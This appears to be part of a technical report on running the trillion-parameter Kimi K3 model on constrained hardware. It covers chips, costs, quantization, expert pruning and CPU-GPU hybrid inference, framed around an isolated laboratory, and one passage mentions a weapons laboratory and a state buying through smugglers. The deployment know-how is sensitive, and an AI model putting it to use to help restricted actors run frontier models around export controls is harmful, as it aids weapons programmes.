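The GB300 and B300 are nearly the same chip, as are the GB200 and B200, so the difference within each pair is a rough measure of what the rack adds. It is 32% for the newer pair and 15% for the older. Moving from the B200 to the B300 adds 53%. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) attributes the rack's advantage to its links. All 72 chips in a rack can exchange tokens at full speed, while eight-chip servers must use a slower network once the experts no longer fit in one server. For a small laboratory, a rack is a modest improvement over ordinary servers.

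Software can matter more than any of these factors. When DeepSeek V4-Pro came out in April, the MI355X gave each user only 1 or 2 tokens a second. AMD's engineers raised its throughput more than 100-fold within 26 days, mostly by replacing generic code with kernels written for the chip. The B200 worked well from the start but still gained about 70% by early June. Shan and colleagues also found a fault in NVIDIA's serving program, TensorRT-LLM, that corrupted V4-Pro's calculations without causing a crash and went unfixed for more than a week. An isolated site that installed the release-day software and never updated it could run at a small fraction of its hardware's potential speed or produce wrong answers.

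Specialised software can also speed up generation for a single user. TileRT, a program that runs the whole model as one continuous kernel, generated 340 tokens a second with GLM-5 on eight B200s, compared with 114 for the best conventional system at the same 8-bit precision. SemiAnalysis notes that TileRT serves only one request at a time and supports only a few models.

### Cost and power

The table compares the K3 tests. Hourly costs are SemiAnalysis' estimates of what a very large cloud company pays to own the chips, except for the H100 figure, which is Hyperstack's rental price for spare capacity. Power is the manufacturers' maximum rating for the accelerators alone.

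| Hardware | Memory | Cost per hour | Chip power | Users at once | Tokens/s per user | Total tokens/s | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 GB300 | 2,300 GB | $18 | 11 kW | 1 | 111 | 111 | software developers |
| 16 GB300 (two replicas, with drafting) | 4,600 GB | $37 | 22 kW | 36 | 56 | 1,460 | chip maker |
| 16 B200 | 2,880 GB | – | 16 kW | 32 | 9 | 298 | cloud company |
| 32 H200 | 4,500 GB | $39 | 22 kW | 4 | 40 | 113 | chip maker |
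| 16 H200 | 2,260 GB | $20 | 11 kW | 1 | 17 | 17 | private user |
| 16 H200 | 2,260 GB | $20 | 11 kW | 54 | about 3 | 147 | private user |
| 32 H100 | 2,560 GB | $64 (rented) | 11 kW | 4 | 3.5 | 14 | cloud company |

The smallest NVIDIA machine that holds K3, with eight GB300s, is also about the cheapest to own and by far the fastest for one user. It costs about $810,000 over five years at SemiAnalysis' rate. An organisation buying one server would pay more than a cloud company that buys thousands, and a buyer who had to use smugglers would pay even more. AMD's MI355X is cheaper, at $1.50 an hour per chip, or $12 an hour for the eight that K3 needs, according to a separate SemiAnalysis comparison, *Kimi K3 2.8T · Performance per Dollar*.

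Power use is higher than the chips' ratings because the processors, networking and cooling also need electricity. Shan and colleagues put the full requirement at about 2.17 kilowatts per B200, more than twice the chip's rating. Sixteen B200s would need about 35 kilowatts, a small load for an industrial site.

The rows can't be used to rank the systems because the prompts, software and number of users differ. Most of the tests are also single runs by firms that sell or rent out the hardware and have little reason to publish a bad result. The user with the H200s has no obvious stake but did not repeat the tests either. None of the tests shows how a machine holds up over months of use by a few dozen people who cannot call the manufacturer.

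### Huawei's Ascend chips

For buyers who cannot get NVIDIA and AMD chips because of US export controls, Huawei's Ascend accelerators are the main alternative with a public record of running large models. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (Xiao, 2025) describes a commercial inference service that runs models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and others on 384 Ascend 910C chips in 48 servers.

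Huawei has published speeds for the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. Each 910C generated a total of 1,943 tokens a second across many users when each user received at least 20 tokens a second, and 538 when each received at least 67. Tom's Hardware quotes a Huawei scientist who said the company published the research partly to build confidence in Chinese chips. The paper's claim to beat NVIDIA is based on tokens per unit of arithmetic power, an odd measure for decode because memory bandwidth usually matters more.

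Each Ascend chip has much less raw capacity than its NVIDIA counterpart. *Optimizing inference engine for large MoE language models* (Tan, 2025), a set of slides from a Huawei research director, lists 3.2 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth per chip, compared with 7.9 for each chip in NVIDIA's 72-chip rack. Huawei compensates by using more chips, and its 384 together have about twice the rack's bandwidth. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* estimates that one B300 does the inference work of roughly three to five Ascend chips. This estimate is modelled rather than measured, but it is consistent with the specifications.

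One Atlas 800 A3 server, with 1,024 GB of memory, can run a 4-bit version of the trillion-parameter Kimi K2.5, according to vLLM's *Kimi K2.5*. The Ascend edition of vLLM has a guide to running Moonshot AI's K3 on four of these servers, with 32 chips in total, each of which the software treats as two processors. Two servers would have enough memory for K3's 1.49 terabytes of weights, but the guide's layout puts a copy of the attention layers on every server. The settings allow 64 requests at once and about 133,000 tokens per request, so the 200,000-token manual would not fit in one request.

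The guide explains how to measure K3's speed but lists no results. The decode formula gives the Ascend servers a ceiling of roughly 220 tokens a second for one user. The sixteen H200s reached 3% of their ceiling and the eight GB300s reached 24% of theirs. If the Ascend servers fell within the same range, they would generate about 7 to 50 tokens a second. Even the low end would be usable for an engineer who can wait a few minutes for an answer.

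Serving many users may be harder. When DeepSeek released V4, Huawei said all its Ascend supernodes could run the model, but the South China Morning Post reported that DeepSeek expected limited throughput until Huawei's Ascend 950 became available in the second half of 2026. MiniMax's results with M4 on the 950DT suggest that the newer chip has eased the throughput limit, at least for a model designed for it.

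## Experiments on quantization and pruning

The machines in those tests held K3 at the precision Moonshot published. An operator with less memory can shrink the model by quantizing it further or by pruning, which deletes some of the weights. Both methods make the model somewhat worse. Few people have measured how much worse K3 gets, and most of the people who measured it also distribute the compressed files.

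### How quantization works

Four bits can encode only 16 values. In MXFP4, the format of K3's experts, these are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. Each block of 32 weights shares a scale, which is a power of two (Kang, Ahn and colleagues, 2026, *Integer-Exact Microscaling*). The software multiplies each stored value by this scale to approximate the original weight.

If the largest weight in a block is 0.05, the standard rule sets the scale at 1/128, so the largest value the block can hold is 6/128, or about 0.047. The weight of 0.05 becomes 0.047, a weight of 0.02 becomes 0.023, and a weight of 0.001 becomes zero. One unusually large weight therefore makes the rounding coarser for the other 31 weights in the block.

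Smaller blocks limit this damage but need more scales. NVIDIA's NVFP4 format has one scale for every 16 weights and allows finer steps between scales. It uses 4.5 bits per weight, compared with 4.25 for MXFP4. *QATFactory* (2026) notes that MXFP4's larger blocks and coarser scales can make it harder to preserve a model's quality. In Kang and colleagues' test on a small model, the error in the layers' output was about 1.6 times as large with MXFP4 as with NVFP4.

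Some weights affect a model's output far more than others, so rounding every weight to the nearest value isn't the best method. To find the important weights, engineers run sample text, called calibration text, through the model and record how strongly each part responds. GPTQ, a widely used method, rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to cancel the error so far. AWQ protects the small share of weights identified as important using the calibration text. Engineers can also give sensitive layers more bits. In *GAMMA* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model averaging 2.5 bits per weight, distributed this way, matched a version with 3 bits for every weight.

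*GSQ* (Dadgarnia, Tabesh and colleagues, 2026) reports that methods that round each weight separately stop working well at about 3 to 4 bits. More complex methods reach lower bit widths by encoding weights in groups. Dadgarnia and colleagues instead search for the combination of rounding choices that best preserves each layer's output. They raised the average score of a published 2-bit file of Qwen3-8B on three benchmarks from 50.0 to 56.3 without changing the format. The quality of a low-bit file therefore depends a good deal on who made it and how.

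All these methods work on a model that has already been trained. Quantization-aware training, which Moonshot used to bring K3's experts down to 4 bits, usually preserves more accuracy but requires a training run. Ordinary training keeps roughly 16 bytes in memory for each parameter. For K3, that would be about 45 terabytes, nearly thirty times the memory needed to run the model. A laboratory that struggles to run K3 could not retrain it at 2 bits, but it could download a 2-bit version if someone else published one.

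Quantizing a model published at 16 bits to 4 bits saves almost three quarters of the memory, usually with a small loss in quality. K3 is published with 4-bit weights, so its 1.56 terabytes already include that saving. Reducing its size further requires going below 4 bits, where quantization is less reliable.

### Unsloth's tests of K3

Unsloth, a company that makes software for running and fine-tuning models, has published the most widely cited compressed versions of K3. They run in llama.cpp, an open-source program that can use ordinary processors as well as GPUs. Unsloth's *Kimi K3 - How to Run Locally* gives these results. The average bits per parameter are calculated from the file sizes.

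| Size | Average bits per parameter | Perplexity | Agreement with the full model on the likeliest next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,560 GB (full model) | 4.5 | 1.46 | 100% by definition |
| 1,510 GB | 4.3 | 1.46 | – |
| 861 GB | 2.5 | 1.74 | 90.4% |
| 711 GB | 2.0 | 2.13 | 84.1% |
| 649 GB | 1.9 | 2.36 | 81.2% |
| 594 GB | 1.7 | 2.58 | 78.9% |

Unsloth labels the first two versions Q8 and Q4, but the Q4 version is only 3% smaller because both keep the experts in Moonshot's original 4-bit format.

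Perplexity measures how well a model predicts an existing text. It is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to each token that actually comes next, so lower is better. The full K3's score of 1.46 means it gave the right token a probability of about 69% on average. The 861 GB version gave it about 58% and the 594 GB version about 39%.

To measure agreement, a tester gives the full and compressed models the same preceding text and counts how often both rank the same token first. The 594 GB version agrees with the full model 78.9% of the time, but this is not the share of its answers that are right. Many disagreements are harmless because several words would do equally well, and the full model's choice is sometimes wrong.

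The figure could also overstate the compressed model's quality. A 1,300-token summary has about 270 positions at which the 594 GB version would rank a different token first. If disagreements were independent, the two versions would agree on 20 tokens in a row less than 1% of the time. In the test, both models return to the same text after each disagreement, but in real use the compressed model continues from its own output, so one bad choice can lead to others. Measuring the effect on accuracy requires a test of complete answers, which Unsloth's figures for K3 do not include.

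Unsloth posted a demonstration on the discussion page of its *Kimi-K3-GGUF*. It gave the 1-bit version and three full models the same prompt, which asked for a simulation of an aquarium that cracks and bursts, and concluded that 1-bit compression can work surprisingly well. A user then ran a similar prompt on the 861 GB version and on Moonshot's own service, and another noticed that the glass had disappeared in the compressed model's simulation. A third user called the usual agreement-type measurements unsatisfying and asked for proper benchmarks. One prompt per model is not enough to rank the models.

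Unsloth made and tested the files, and it benefits when people choose them. It also reports that rival versions are far worse, including a 619 GB file with a perplexity of 54.6.

### An independent comparison and the removal of experts

Hugging Face user qtum tested Unsloth's smallest version against two of qtum's own on the same machine, with the same software and text. qtum also has files to promote, but qtum's *Kimi-K3-GGUF* gives the settings and error bars, and reports that Unsloth's file scored best of the three.

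| Version | Size | Experts per layer | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,454 GiB (1,561 GB) | 896 | 1.345 ± 0.042 |
| Unsloth, 1-bit | 553 GiB (594 GB) | 896 | 1.882 ± 0.045 |
| qtum, 1-bit | 540 GiB (580 GB) | 896 | 1.919 ± 0.047 |
| qtum, 1-bit with pruning | 503 GiB (540 GB) | 832 | 1.963 ± 0.049 |

The same 594 GB file has 40% higher perplexity than the full model in this test and 77% higher in Unsloth's. Perplexity depends on the text and settings, so scores are comparable only within the same test.

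qtum wanted a version that fits in 512 GiB, a common memory size for large workstations and servers. Quantization alone was not enough. With the experts at 1.56 bits per weight and most other parts at about 4 bits, the estimated size was still 525 GiB, and the finished file came to 540 GiB because llama.cpp automatically gave some layers more bits.

qtum also tried two cruder formats called Q1_0 and Q2_0. The file shrank to 467 GiB, but perplexity rose to about 500,000, so the model was useless. Q1_0 keeps only the sign of each weight and one shared size for every 128 weights. Q2_0 bases its scale on the largest weight in the block, so one outlier can flatten the rest. These formats suit models trained at such low precision from the start. A "1-bit" label therefore says little about whether a file works. Unsloth's and qtum's versions use a better format for the experts and keep the sensitive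 parts at higher precision. In qtum's case, the router, which chooses the experts for each token, stays at 32 bits, because errors there would send tokens to the wrong experts.

To get below 512 GiB, qtum removed 64 of the 896 experts in each layer. The calibration run had recorded how often each expert was used and how strong its signals were. qtum combined the two into a score and deleted the lowest-scoring experts. The deleted experts accounted for about 0.6% of the total signal in a typical layer and 2% in the worst. The pruned file leaves less than 9 GiB of a 512 GiB machine's memory for everything else, so an operator would probably need a graphics card's memory as well.

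The pruned version's perplexity was higher by 0.044 ± 0.068, which is not statistically significant. The removal may still have made the model worse, because the test covered only twelve passages of 512 tokens and the result is compatible with an increase of up to about 0.18. The test text also came from WikiText-2, the collection of Wikipedia articles that supplied the English part of the calibration text. An expert rarely needed for general articles and common code may still matter for an unusual subject.

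qtum's calibration text was 35% code, 30% English, 25% Chinese and 10% other material. qtum warns that compression can silently weaken the model on whatever the text underrepresents, which here probably includes Korean, Persian and Russian technical writing. A weapons laboratory should be particularly wary of this, and could repeat the calibration with its own documents. qtum's run took about 11 hours on a server with eight H100s and 2 terabytes of ordinary memory. A state would need only one such machine, and could then copy the result to smaller ones.

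There are better ways to choose what to delete. *REAP the Experts* (2025) also accounts for how heavily the router weights each expert's output, and reports high accuracy on a range of writing and coding tasks. Lee and colleagues' method removes half the weights inside each expert instead of removing whole experts. With the remaining weights at 4 bits, Kimi K2.5 kept 96.1% of its average score on six benchmarks, compared with 82% to 91% for three simpler methods at the same level of compression. A 30-billion-parameter model kept only 89.3% with Lee and colleagues' method, which suggests that larger models tolerate compression better.

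### What low-bit models lose in demanding work

*Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (NVIDIA, 2026) gives the clearest published comparison of one model at high and low precision. NVIDIA wanted a model that would fit in 24 GB on its desktop machines, so it reduced the experts of a 74-billion-parameter model to about 2 bits, then retrained the compressed model on 26 billion tokens to imitate the original. The last column gives NVIDIA's results for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has about half as many parameters.

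| Test | Bolt at 16 bits (148 GB) | Bolt at 2 bits (22 GB) | Qwen3.6-35B at 16 bits (about 70 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 88.8 | 86.4 | 83.4 |
| Very hard academic questions (HLE) | 28.7 | 25.3 | 19.6 |
| Scientific programming (SciCode) | 44.5 | 41.0 | 35.3 |
| Long documents (AA-LCR) | 67.4 | 64.1 | 61.1 |
| Factual recall (AA-Omniscience) | 21.8 | 16.9 | 19.5 |
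| Agent work in a terminal (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 53.9 | 51.0 | 44.4 |

The 2-bit version lost less than 3% of its score on science questions but 22% on factual recall. A laboratory that tested it only on science questions would miss the larger loss in factual recall.

Quantization seem​s to affect recall of rare facts the most. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (Sathyanarayanan and Xu, 2026) compared settings that raised perplexity by 6% to 16% and found that the models' accuracy when answering from memory fell by 10% to 23%. A model was six to eight times as likely to lose a fact that none of three other models knew as one that all three knew. The experiment rounded the intermediate values that pass between layers rather than the weights, so it is only indirect evidence about K3's compressed files, although the conclusions were the same when the weights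 were also reduced to 4 bits. For quantization of the weights alone, *Through a Compressed Lens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a modest average loss of factual recall, which was larger in smaller models. An engineer working from a manual in the prompt would depend less on the model's memory than one asking about an obscure material.

Errors have more time to build up during long reasoning. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods of quantizing models after training. At 4 bits, Qwen3-30B's average reasoning score changed by less than 1 point with most methods. At 3 bits, it fell by 0.1 to 10.4 points, depending on the method. The smaller Qwen3-4B's score on 30 competition mathematics problems fell from 76.7% to 63.3% with the best 3-bit method and to 20.0% with the worst.

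The compressed models also wrote more before answering. With simple rounding excluded, Qwen3-30B's reasoning was 4% to 14% longer at 4 bits and 19% to 60% longer at 3 bits. Qwen3-4B produced each token faster at 4 bits than at 16 but took slightly longer to finish one benchmark, 292 seconds instead of 285. K3's reasoning cannot be turned off, so a compressed copy may give a laboratory fewer answers a day than its tokens per second suggest.

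Other experiments found the same pattern at low precision. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model reduced to 3 bits wrote twice as much on coding problems, while its accuracy fell from 17.5% to 4.5%. A 14-billion-parameter model lost only 4.0% on average. *Right On Q* (Zheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) reports that low-bit models often fail to finish within a token limit that is enough for the original, even after existing forms of quantization-aware training. *Beyond 4 bits* (2026) reports that at 2 bits, every model tested kept roughly 90% of its score on question answering, but the share kept on tasks requiring longer output ranged from 51% to 100%. On the longer tasks, a mixture-of-experts version of Qwen3 lost almost nothing, while OLMoE, also a mixture-of-experts model, kept only 64%. We therefore can't predict from K3's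 design alone how much of its performance it would keep at low precision.

The evidence on long documents is older and more alarming. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala and Atmakuru, 2025) tested five models on inputs of more than 64,000 tokens and on long outputs. The average loss was about 0.8% at 8 bits, but some 4-bit versions lost up to 59% on particular tasks. With one 4-bit method, Llama-3.1 70B lost 32% on a task where Qwen-2.5 72B held up well. Mekala and Atmakuru advise particular care with languages other than English. NVIDIA's newer model lost only 5% on long documents at 2 bits, so careful retraining can probably prevent most of this loss. The K3 files have not been retrained this way, and qtum's test passages were far shorter than a 200,000-token equipment manual.

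Quantization can cause an agent to make more mistakes with little change in its benchmark score, because the agent can retry. In *Flat Score, Amplified Failures*, Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested models as customer-service agents at 16 and 4 bits. Gemma-4-31B's success rate on telecom tasks fell only from 66.7% to 65.4% at 4 bits, but the share of its tool calls that named a tool it did not have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. The benchmark allows ten failed calls per task, which was usually enough for the model to recover. With only two allowed, the 4-bit version would have scored 16.7 points lower than the 16-bit version. The rate of these errors rose significantly in only two of ten combinations of model and task, both involving models that already made this mistake at 16 bits.

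Coding agents show a similar effect. *Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) found no statistically significant loss of accuracy at 4 bits. However, one 7-billion-parameter model that had solved 17 problems without testing its code solved none that way at 4 bits, and made up the difference by running and correcting its programs. The largest model's score fell by about 3 points from 13.9%, which narrowly missed significance, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a real loss. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (Hu, 2026) shows that small tests can be unstable: with twenty tasks, the difference between 8-bit and 4-bit versions of one model ranged from −50 to +35 points depending on the prompt.

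A laboratory whose agents can run and check their code immediately could tolerate a good deal of model compression. Compression would cause more trouble if each failed attempt used up a day on a shared simulation cluster.

### When a smaller model becomes the better choice

An operator with a fixed amount of memory can fill it with a large model at few bits per weight or a smaller model at more bits. NVIDIA's results favour the large model. At 2 bits, Bolt beat the 16-bit Qwen on five of the six tests in the table while using less than a third of the memory. But NVIDIA had to retrain Bolt, and Qwen still did better on factual recall. Research on low-bit training also supports using fewer bits. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) estimates that, for a memory budget of 8 GB, models trained for low precision do best at 1 or 2 bits per weight. *Compute-Optimal Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) finds that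 the best number of bits falls as the amount of training rises.

Quantization after training, the kind available for K3, gives more mixed results. *Not All Bits Are Equal* (Kim, Ewer et al., 2025) compared Qwen3 models of different sizes at equal memory, counting both the weights and the KV cache. On knowledge-heavy science questions, larger models at 4 bits generally scored higher. On competition mathematics, the 8-billion-parameter model at 8 bits beat the 14-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, and the 14-billion-parameter model at 8 bits beat the 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. All of these models are far smaller than K3, and none was tested below 4 bits.

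Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model with a trillion parameters, is a useful comparison because its experts also come at 4 bits. Unsloth's *Kimi K2.6* offers a 2-bit version of about 350 GB, compared with about 600 GB for the full model. Perplexity rises from 1.84 to 2.41, or 31%. K3's 861 GB version saves about the same share of memory with a 19% rise in perplexity, although the tests may have used different text. K3 therefore seems to tolerate this level of compression at least as well as K2.6.

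The full K2.6 needs almost exactly as much memory as K3's 594 GB version, and DeepSeek V4-Pro at 4 bits takes up at least 830 GB, close to K3's 861 GB version. Comparing these pairs on reasoning and agent tasks would largely show whether a compressed K3 performs better than other models that need similar memory, but no one has published the compressed K3's scores on such tasks.

K3's lead over smaller models gives a rough idea of how far compression can lower its scores before a smaller model does as well. In Unsloth's benchmark table, the full K3 scores 93.5 on GPQA Diamond and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scores 91.2. GLM-5, an earlier model in the same family as GLM-5.2, has only 744 billion parameters. NVIDIA's model lost 2.4 points on GPQA Diamond at 2 bits, even with retraining, and a similar loss would erase K3's 2.3-point lead. On DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, K3 leads by 67.5 to 46.2,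 so a compressed version could lose much more before falling behind.

The practical limit for K3 is therefore probably about 2.5 bits per parameter, which saves 45% of the memory. At that size it likely remains better than a smaller model for programming, though perhaps not for recalling obscure facts. At 1.7 bits, which saves 62%, a smaller model at its original precision is the safer choice for long reasoning and agent work. A published 2-bit version of K3 with retraining could change these limits.

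Making the model 45% smaller can still halve the number of servers it needs. The full K3 needs two servers with eight H200s each, while the 861 GB version fits on one and leaves more than 200 GB of memory for the engineers' text.

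## Experiments on CPU and hybrid CPU-GPU inference

Even the 861 GB version of K3 fills a server of data-centre accelerators if all its parameters must be in the accelerators' memory. But an ordinary two-processor server can hold a terabyte or more of system memory, and several groups have run models of 671 billion parameters or more from that memory. Some also used one or two consumer graphics cards (GPUs). In this arrangement, called hybrid inference, the server's main processors (CPUs) handle most of the parameters and the GPUs handle the rest.

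### Why mixture-of-experts models suit ordinary servers

System memory is slower than the memory on an accelerator but much cheaper. Wang and colleagues estimate that it costs about $3 a gigabyte, compared with $30 for high-bandwidth memory, although system memory has become far more expensive in 2026. The lower speed matters less with a mixture-of-experts model, because the CPUs read only a few experts for each token.

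DeepSeek-V3 is easy to split between GPU memory and system memory. The parts that every token uses, mainly attention and the shared experts, contain about 17 billion of its 671 billion parameters and fit on one graphics card at 8 bits. *KTransformers* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2025) kept the other 654 billion, the routed experts, in system memory. Each token uses only about 20 billion of those, so at 8 bits the CPUs read about 20 GB per token.

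When a token is routed to an expert whose weights are in system memory, the software can either copy the weights to the GPU or do the arithmetic on the CPU. Copying is slow because the link to the GPU in Chen and colleagues' server carries at most 32 GB a second, while the two CPUs can read their memory at about 440 GB a second. Copying 20 GB for each token would take over 0.6 seconds, compared with less than 0.05 seconds to read it in place. If the CPU does the arithmetic, only the token's intermediate values, which are tiny, have to cross the link.

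An operator can avoid some copying by keeping popular experts on the GPU, but generation is still much slower than with all the experts there. In *MELINOE*, Raje, Nayak and Joshi (2026) ran Phi-3.5-MoE on an H100. The model generated 19.9 tokens a second with all its experts on the GPU, 8.0 with half and 4.4 with a quarter. Developers usually train models to spread work evenly among experts, so no small group handles most of it. In another model, OLMoE, the eight busiest of 64 experts handled only 31% of the work for a given text.

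Copying experts to the GPU does pay off during prefill, because hundreds or thousands of prompt tokens can share each copied expert. *A 35B Hybrid-Attention Mixture-of-Experts Model on a 6GB 2011 GPU* (2026) describes an extreme case in which the software streams experts through the graphics card to process the prompt, then runs decode entirely on the CPU.

### KTransformers

Chen and colleagues used a server with two 36-core Intel Xeon processors, 2 terabytes of memory and one GPU. With existing hybrid software, DeepSeek-V3 at 16 bits generated 4.68 tokens a second, and the GPU was idle most of the time. The table shows the largest gain across three models from each change introduced in their program, KTransformers.

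| Change | Decode | Prefill |
|---|---|---|
| CPU code written specially for experts | 2.22× | 3.14× |
| Splitting each expert between the two processors | 1.63× | 1.22× |
| Sharing work among cores as they become free | almost none | 1.83× |
| Starting all the GPU's work as one recorded series | 1.23× | slight |
| Expert deferral | 1.45× | not used |

The second change matters because each processor reads its own memory at 220 GB a second but the other processor's at only 125. When the software gives each processor half of every expert, both can work from their own memory. The fourth change removes the delay of starting GPU kernels one at a time. One of the older programs started more than 7,000 kernels for every token.

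Expert deferral slightly changes the model's calculation. Normally the GPU waits for all of a layer's experts before starting the next layer. With deferral, it waits only for the highest-ranked experts and adds the others' results one layer later, so the CPU and GPU can work at the same time. Deferring six of DeepSeek-V3's eight experts lowered its average score on LiveBench, a broad set of tests, by 0.5%, compared with 13.3% when the same six were left out.

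The gains in the table come from different models, so multiplying them would overstate the total gain. For DeepSeek-V3 at 16 bits, KTransformers reached 5.87 tokens a second without deferral and about a third more with it. At 4 bits, it reached about 16 tokens a second.

Chen and colleagues say that hundreds of machines run KTransformers in places that need local deployment, for security or to study the models' internals. An early version ran DeepSeek-V3 at 4 bits in 14 GB of GPU memory and 382 GB of system memory, according to KTransformers' *GPT-4/o1-level Local VSCode Copilot on a Desktop with only 24GB VRAM* (2025). The fastest CPU code requires recent Xeons with special matrix instructions, and LMSYS's *Accelerating Hybrid Inference in SGLang with KTransformers CPU Kernels* (2025) recommends these processors. In March 2026, the KTransformers developers added support for processors with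 only the older AVX2 instructions, so an operator can also use servers several generations old.

### Wang and colleagues' server

Wang and colleagues, at Tsinghua University and a chip company, wanted one server to feel like a commercial cloud service, generating at least 20 tokens a second and taking no more than 30 seconds to produce the first token. Their server has two AMD EPYC 9355 processors, 1.15 terabytes of DDR5 memory with a nominal bandwidth of 1,228 GB a second, and two RTX 5090 graphics cards with 32 GB each.

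The CPUs process prompts of up to about 4,000 tokens. For longer ones, the software streams the whole model through the GPU. It copies the next experts' weights to the GPU while running the current experts and freeing the space used by earlier ones. This requires a GPU buffer of about 11 to 17 GB, enough for one layer's experts. In a 32,000-token prompt, each expert processes an average of 1,000 tokens while it is on the GPU, which makes the copying worthwhile.

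One RTX 5090 processed prompts this way at up to 1,200 tokens a second, more than ten times as fast as the CPUs alone, and finished 32,000 tokens within 30 seconds. Two cards reached 1,800 tokens a second and finished 45,000 tokens in the same time. Wang and colleagues also reduced the data that the cards exchange. Without this, the second card would have added less speed, because consumer cards have no fast link between them.

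During decode, the attention layers and shared experts stay on the GPU and the CPUs compute the routed experts. DeepSeek published its weights in an 8-bit format that the CPUs cannot multiply directly. Earlier systems either expanded the weights to 16 bits, which doubled the memory needed, or compressed them further. Wang and colleagues' code expands the weights only inside the processor, just before multiplying them, and applies each scaling factor once per block of 128 weights instead of repeatedly. In a test of this code alone, the CPUs read weights at 947 GB a second, 77% of the nominal bandwidth, compared with 678 GB a second for a more conventional version.

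Wang and colleagues also reduced the time processor cores spend waiting for one another. In KTransformers, all cores could have to wait for the slowest expert to finish the first stage of a layer's calculation before starting the second. They made each expert's second stage depend only on its own first stage.

DeepSeek-R1, which has the same design as DeepSeek-V3, generated 21.5 tokens a second at its original 8-bit precision, and about 20 with 32,000 tokens of context. Kimi K2, which has a trillion parameters, generated 22.4. At 4 bits, DeepSeek-R1 reached 28 tokens a second, compared with 22 when run on the same server with KTransformers and 14 with ik_llama.cpp, another popular program. Halving the precision raised the speed by only 30% because the CPUs' work on experts takes about 60% of the time per token.

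These decode comparisons are fair, since all the programs ran on one machine. The prefill comparison with KTransformers is weaker because it uses speeds that Chen and colleagues published for a different server, and estimates for prompts longer than 8,000 tokens. The models' accuracy seems intact, with scores on two knowledge tests within 1.2 points of the developers' own. Wang and colleagues did not test cheaper servers but expect decode speed to fall roughly in proportion to memory bandwidth.

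### Running without a GPU

An operator with no graphics card can still get a usable decode speed. *Why EPYC 9175F's 512MB L3 Cache Accelerates MoE Inference* tests Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model, on a single 16-core AMD processor with 768 GB of DDR5 memory, without using the machine's GPU. At about 4 bits per parameter, the model took up 522 GB and generated 12.9 tokens a second. It generated 9.3 tokens a second with the software configured for 128,000 tokens of context and three cores left free for other work.

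The experts for one token did not fit in this processor's cache, the very fast memory on the chip, because each token needs about 16 GB and the cache holds 0.5 GB. The tester had chosen the processor for its unusually large cache, hoping the experts would fit. The tester still thinks the cache helps by holding small parts the model uses constantly, but did not compare this processor with one that has less cache. Adding cores beyond thirteen raised the decode speed by only about 10%, which suggests memory bandwidth was the main limit.

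Prefill is the main difficulty for a CPU-only machine. This one processed prompts at about 24 tokens a second, so the 200,000-token equipment manual would take well over two hours. But the software can save the processed text and reuse it, so a laboratory could load its standard manuals overnight and ask questions about them the next day. Each new long document would still require a long wait.

### What the hybrid method implies for K3

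Wang and colleagues did not test K3, so the speeds in the next few paragraphs are extrapolations from their DeepSeek and Kimi K2 results.

K3 has more than four times as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3, but the CPUs would read only slightly more expert weights per token, about 26 GB at K3's original precision compared with about 20 GB for DeepSeek-V3 at 8 bits. K3's experts take up 1,446 GB in total, so Wang and colleagues' server would need larger memory modules or more heavily compressed experts.

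The parts of K3 that every token uses are a bigger obstacle. They take up about 111 GB at 16 bits, but two RTX 5090s have 64 GB in total. At 8 bits they would take up about 55 GB, leaving room for the manual's cache but not for the 16 GB buffer needed to stream a full layer of K3's experts. At 4 bits they would take up about 30 GB and everything would fit, but the loss of accuracy is unknown.

In Wang and colleagues' system, each of DeepSeek's 61 layers takes about 450 microseconds on the CPUs and 350 on the GPU. Scaling the CPU time by the bytes read gives about 35 milliseconds per token for K3. The GPU time is harder to estimate. It would be about 32 milliseconds if it scales only with the number of layers, of which K3 has 93, and about 70 if it scales with the size of the always-active weights at 8 bits. Adding the CPU and GPU times gives roughly 10 to 15 tokens a second for one user,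 assuming someone writes CPU code for K3's 4-bit format that is as efficient as Wang and colleagues' code for 8-bit weights.

The link to the GPU should not be the main limit on long prompts. A current graphics card can receive about 64 GB a second, so transferring K3's experts would take at least 23 seconds, well under the roughly 75 seconds already estimated for the arithmetic on a 32,000-token prompt. One card would take perhaps 12 minutes to process the manual, and the engineer would then wait several more minutes for K3 to reason and write the summary.

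### What users have achieved with K3

Users' own results are much slower. Daily News' *First Kimi K3 benchmark on home lab achieves 4 tokens per second* summarises a test with 768 GB of DDR5 memory and two RTX 5090s. The user ran a 2-bit version of K3 in a modified copy of llama.cpp. It generated about 4 tokens a second and processed prompts at 50 to 70 tokens a second. At that rate, the manual would take about an hour.

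The gap between 4 tokens a second and the extrapolated 10 to 15 probably has several causes. Llama.cpp lacks most of Wang and colleagues' improvements, and the machine may have had much less memory bandwidth than their two-processor server. It may also have run short of memory. At a little over 2.6 bits per weight in the Q2_K format used, K3 would take up about 900 GB, roughly the combined capacity of the machine's RAM and graphics cards. The speed rose during the test, as it would if the software first had to load part of the model from disk. The figure of 4 is approximate because the standard benchmark program crashed.

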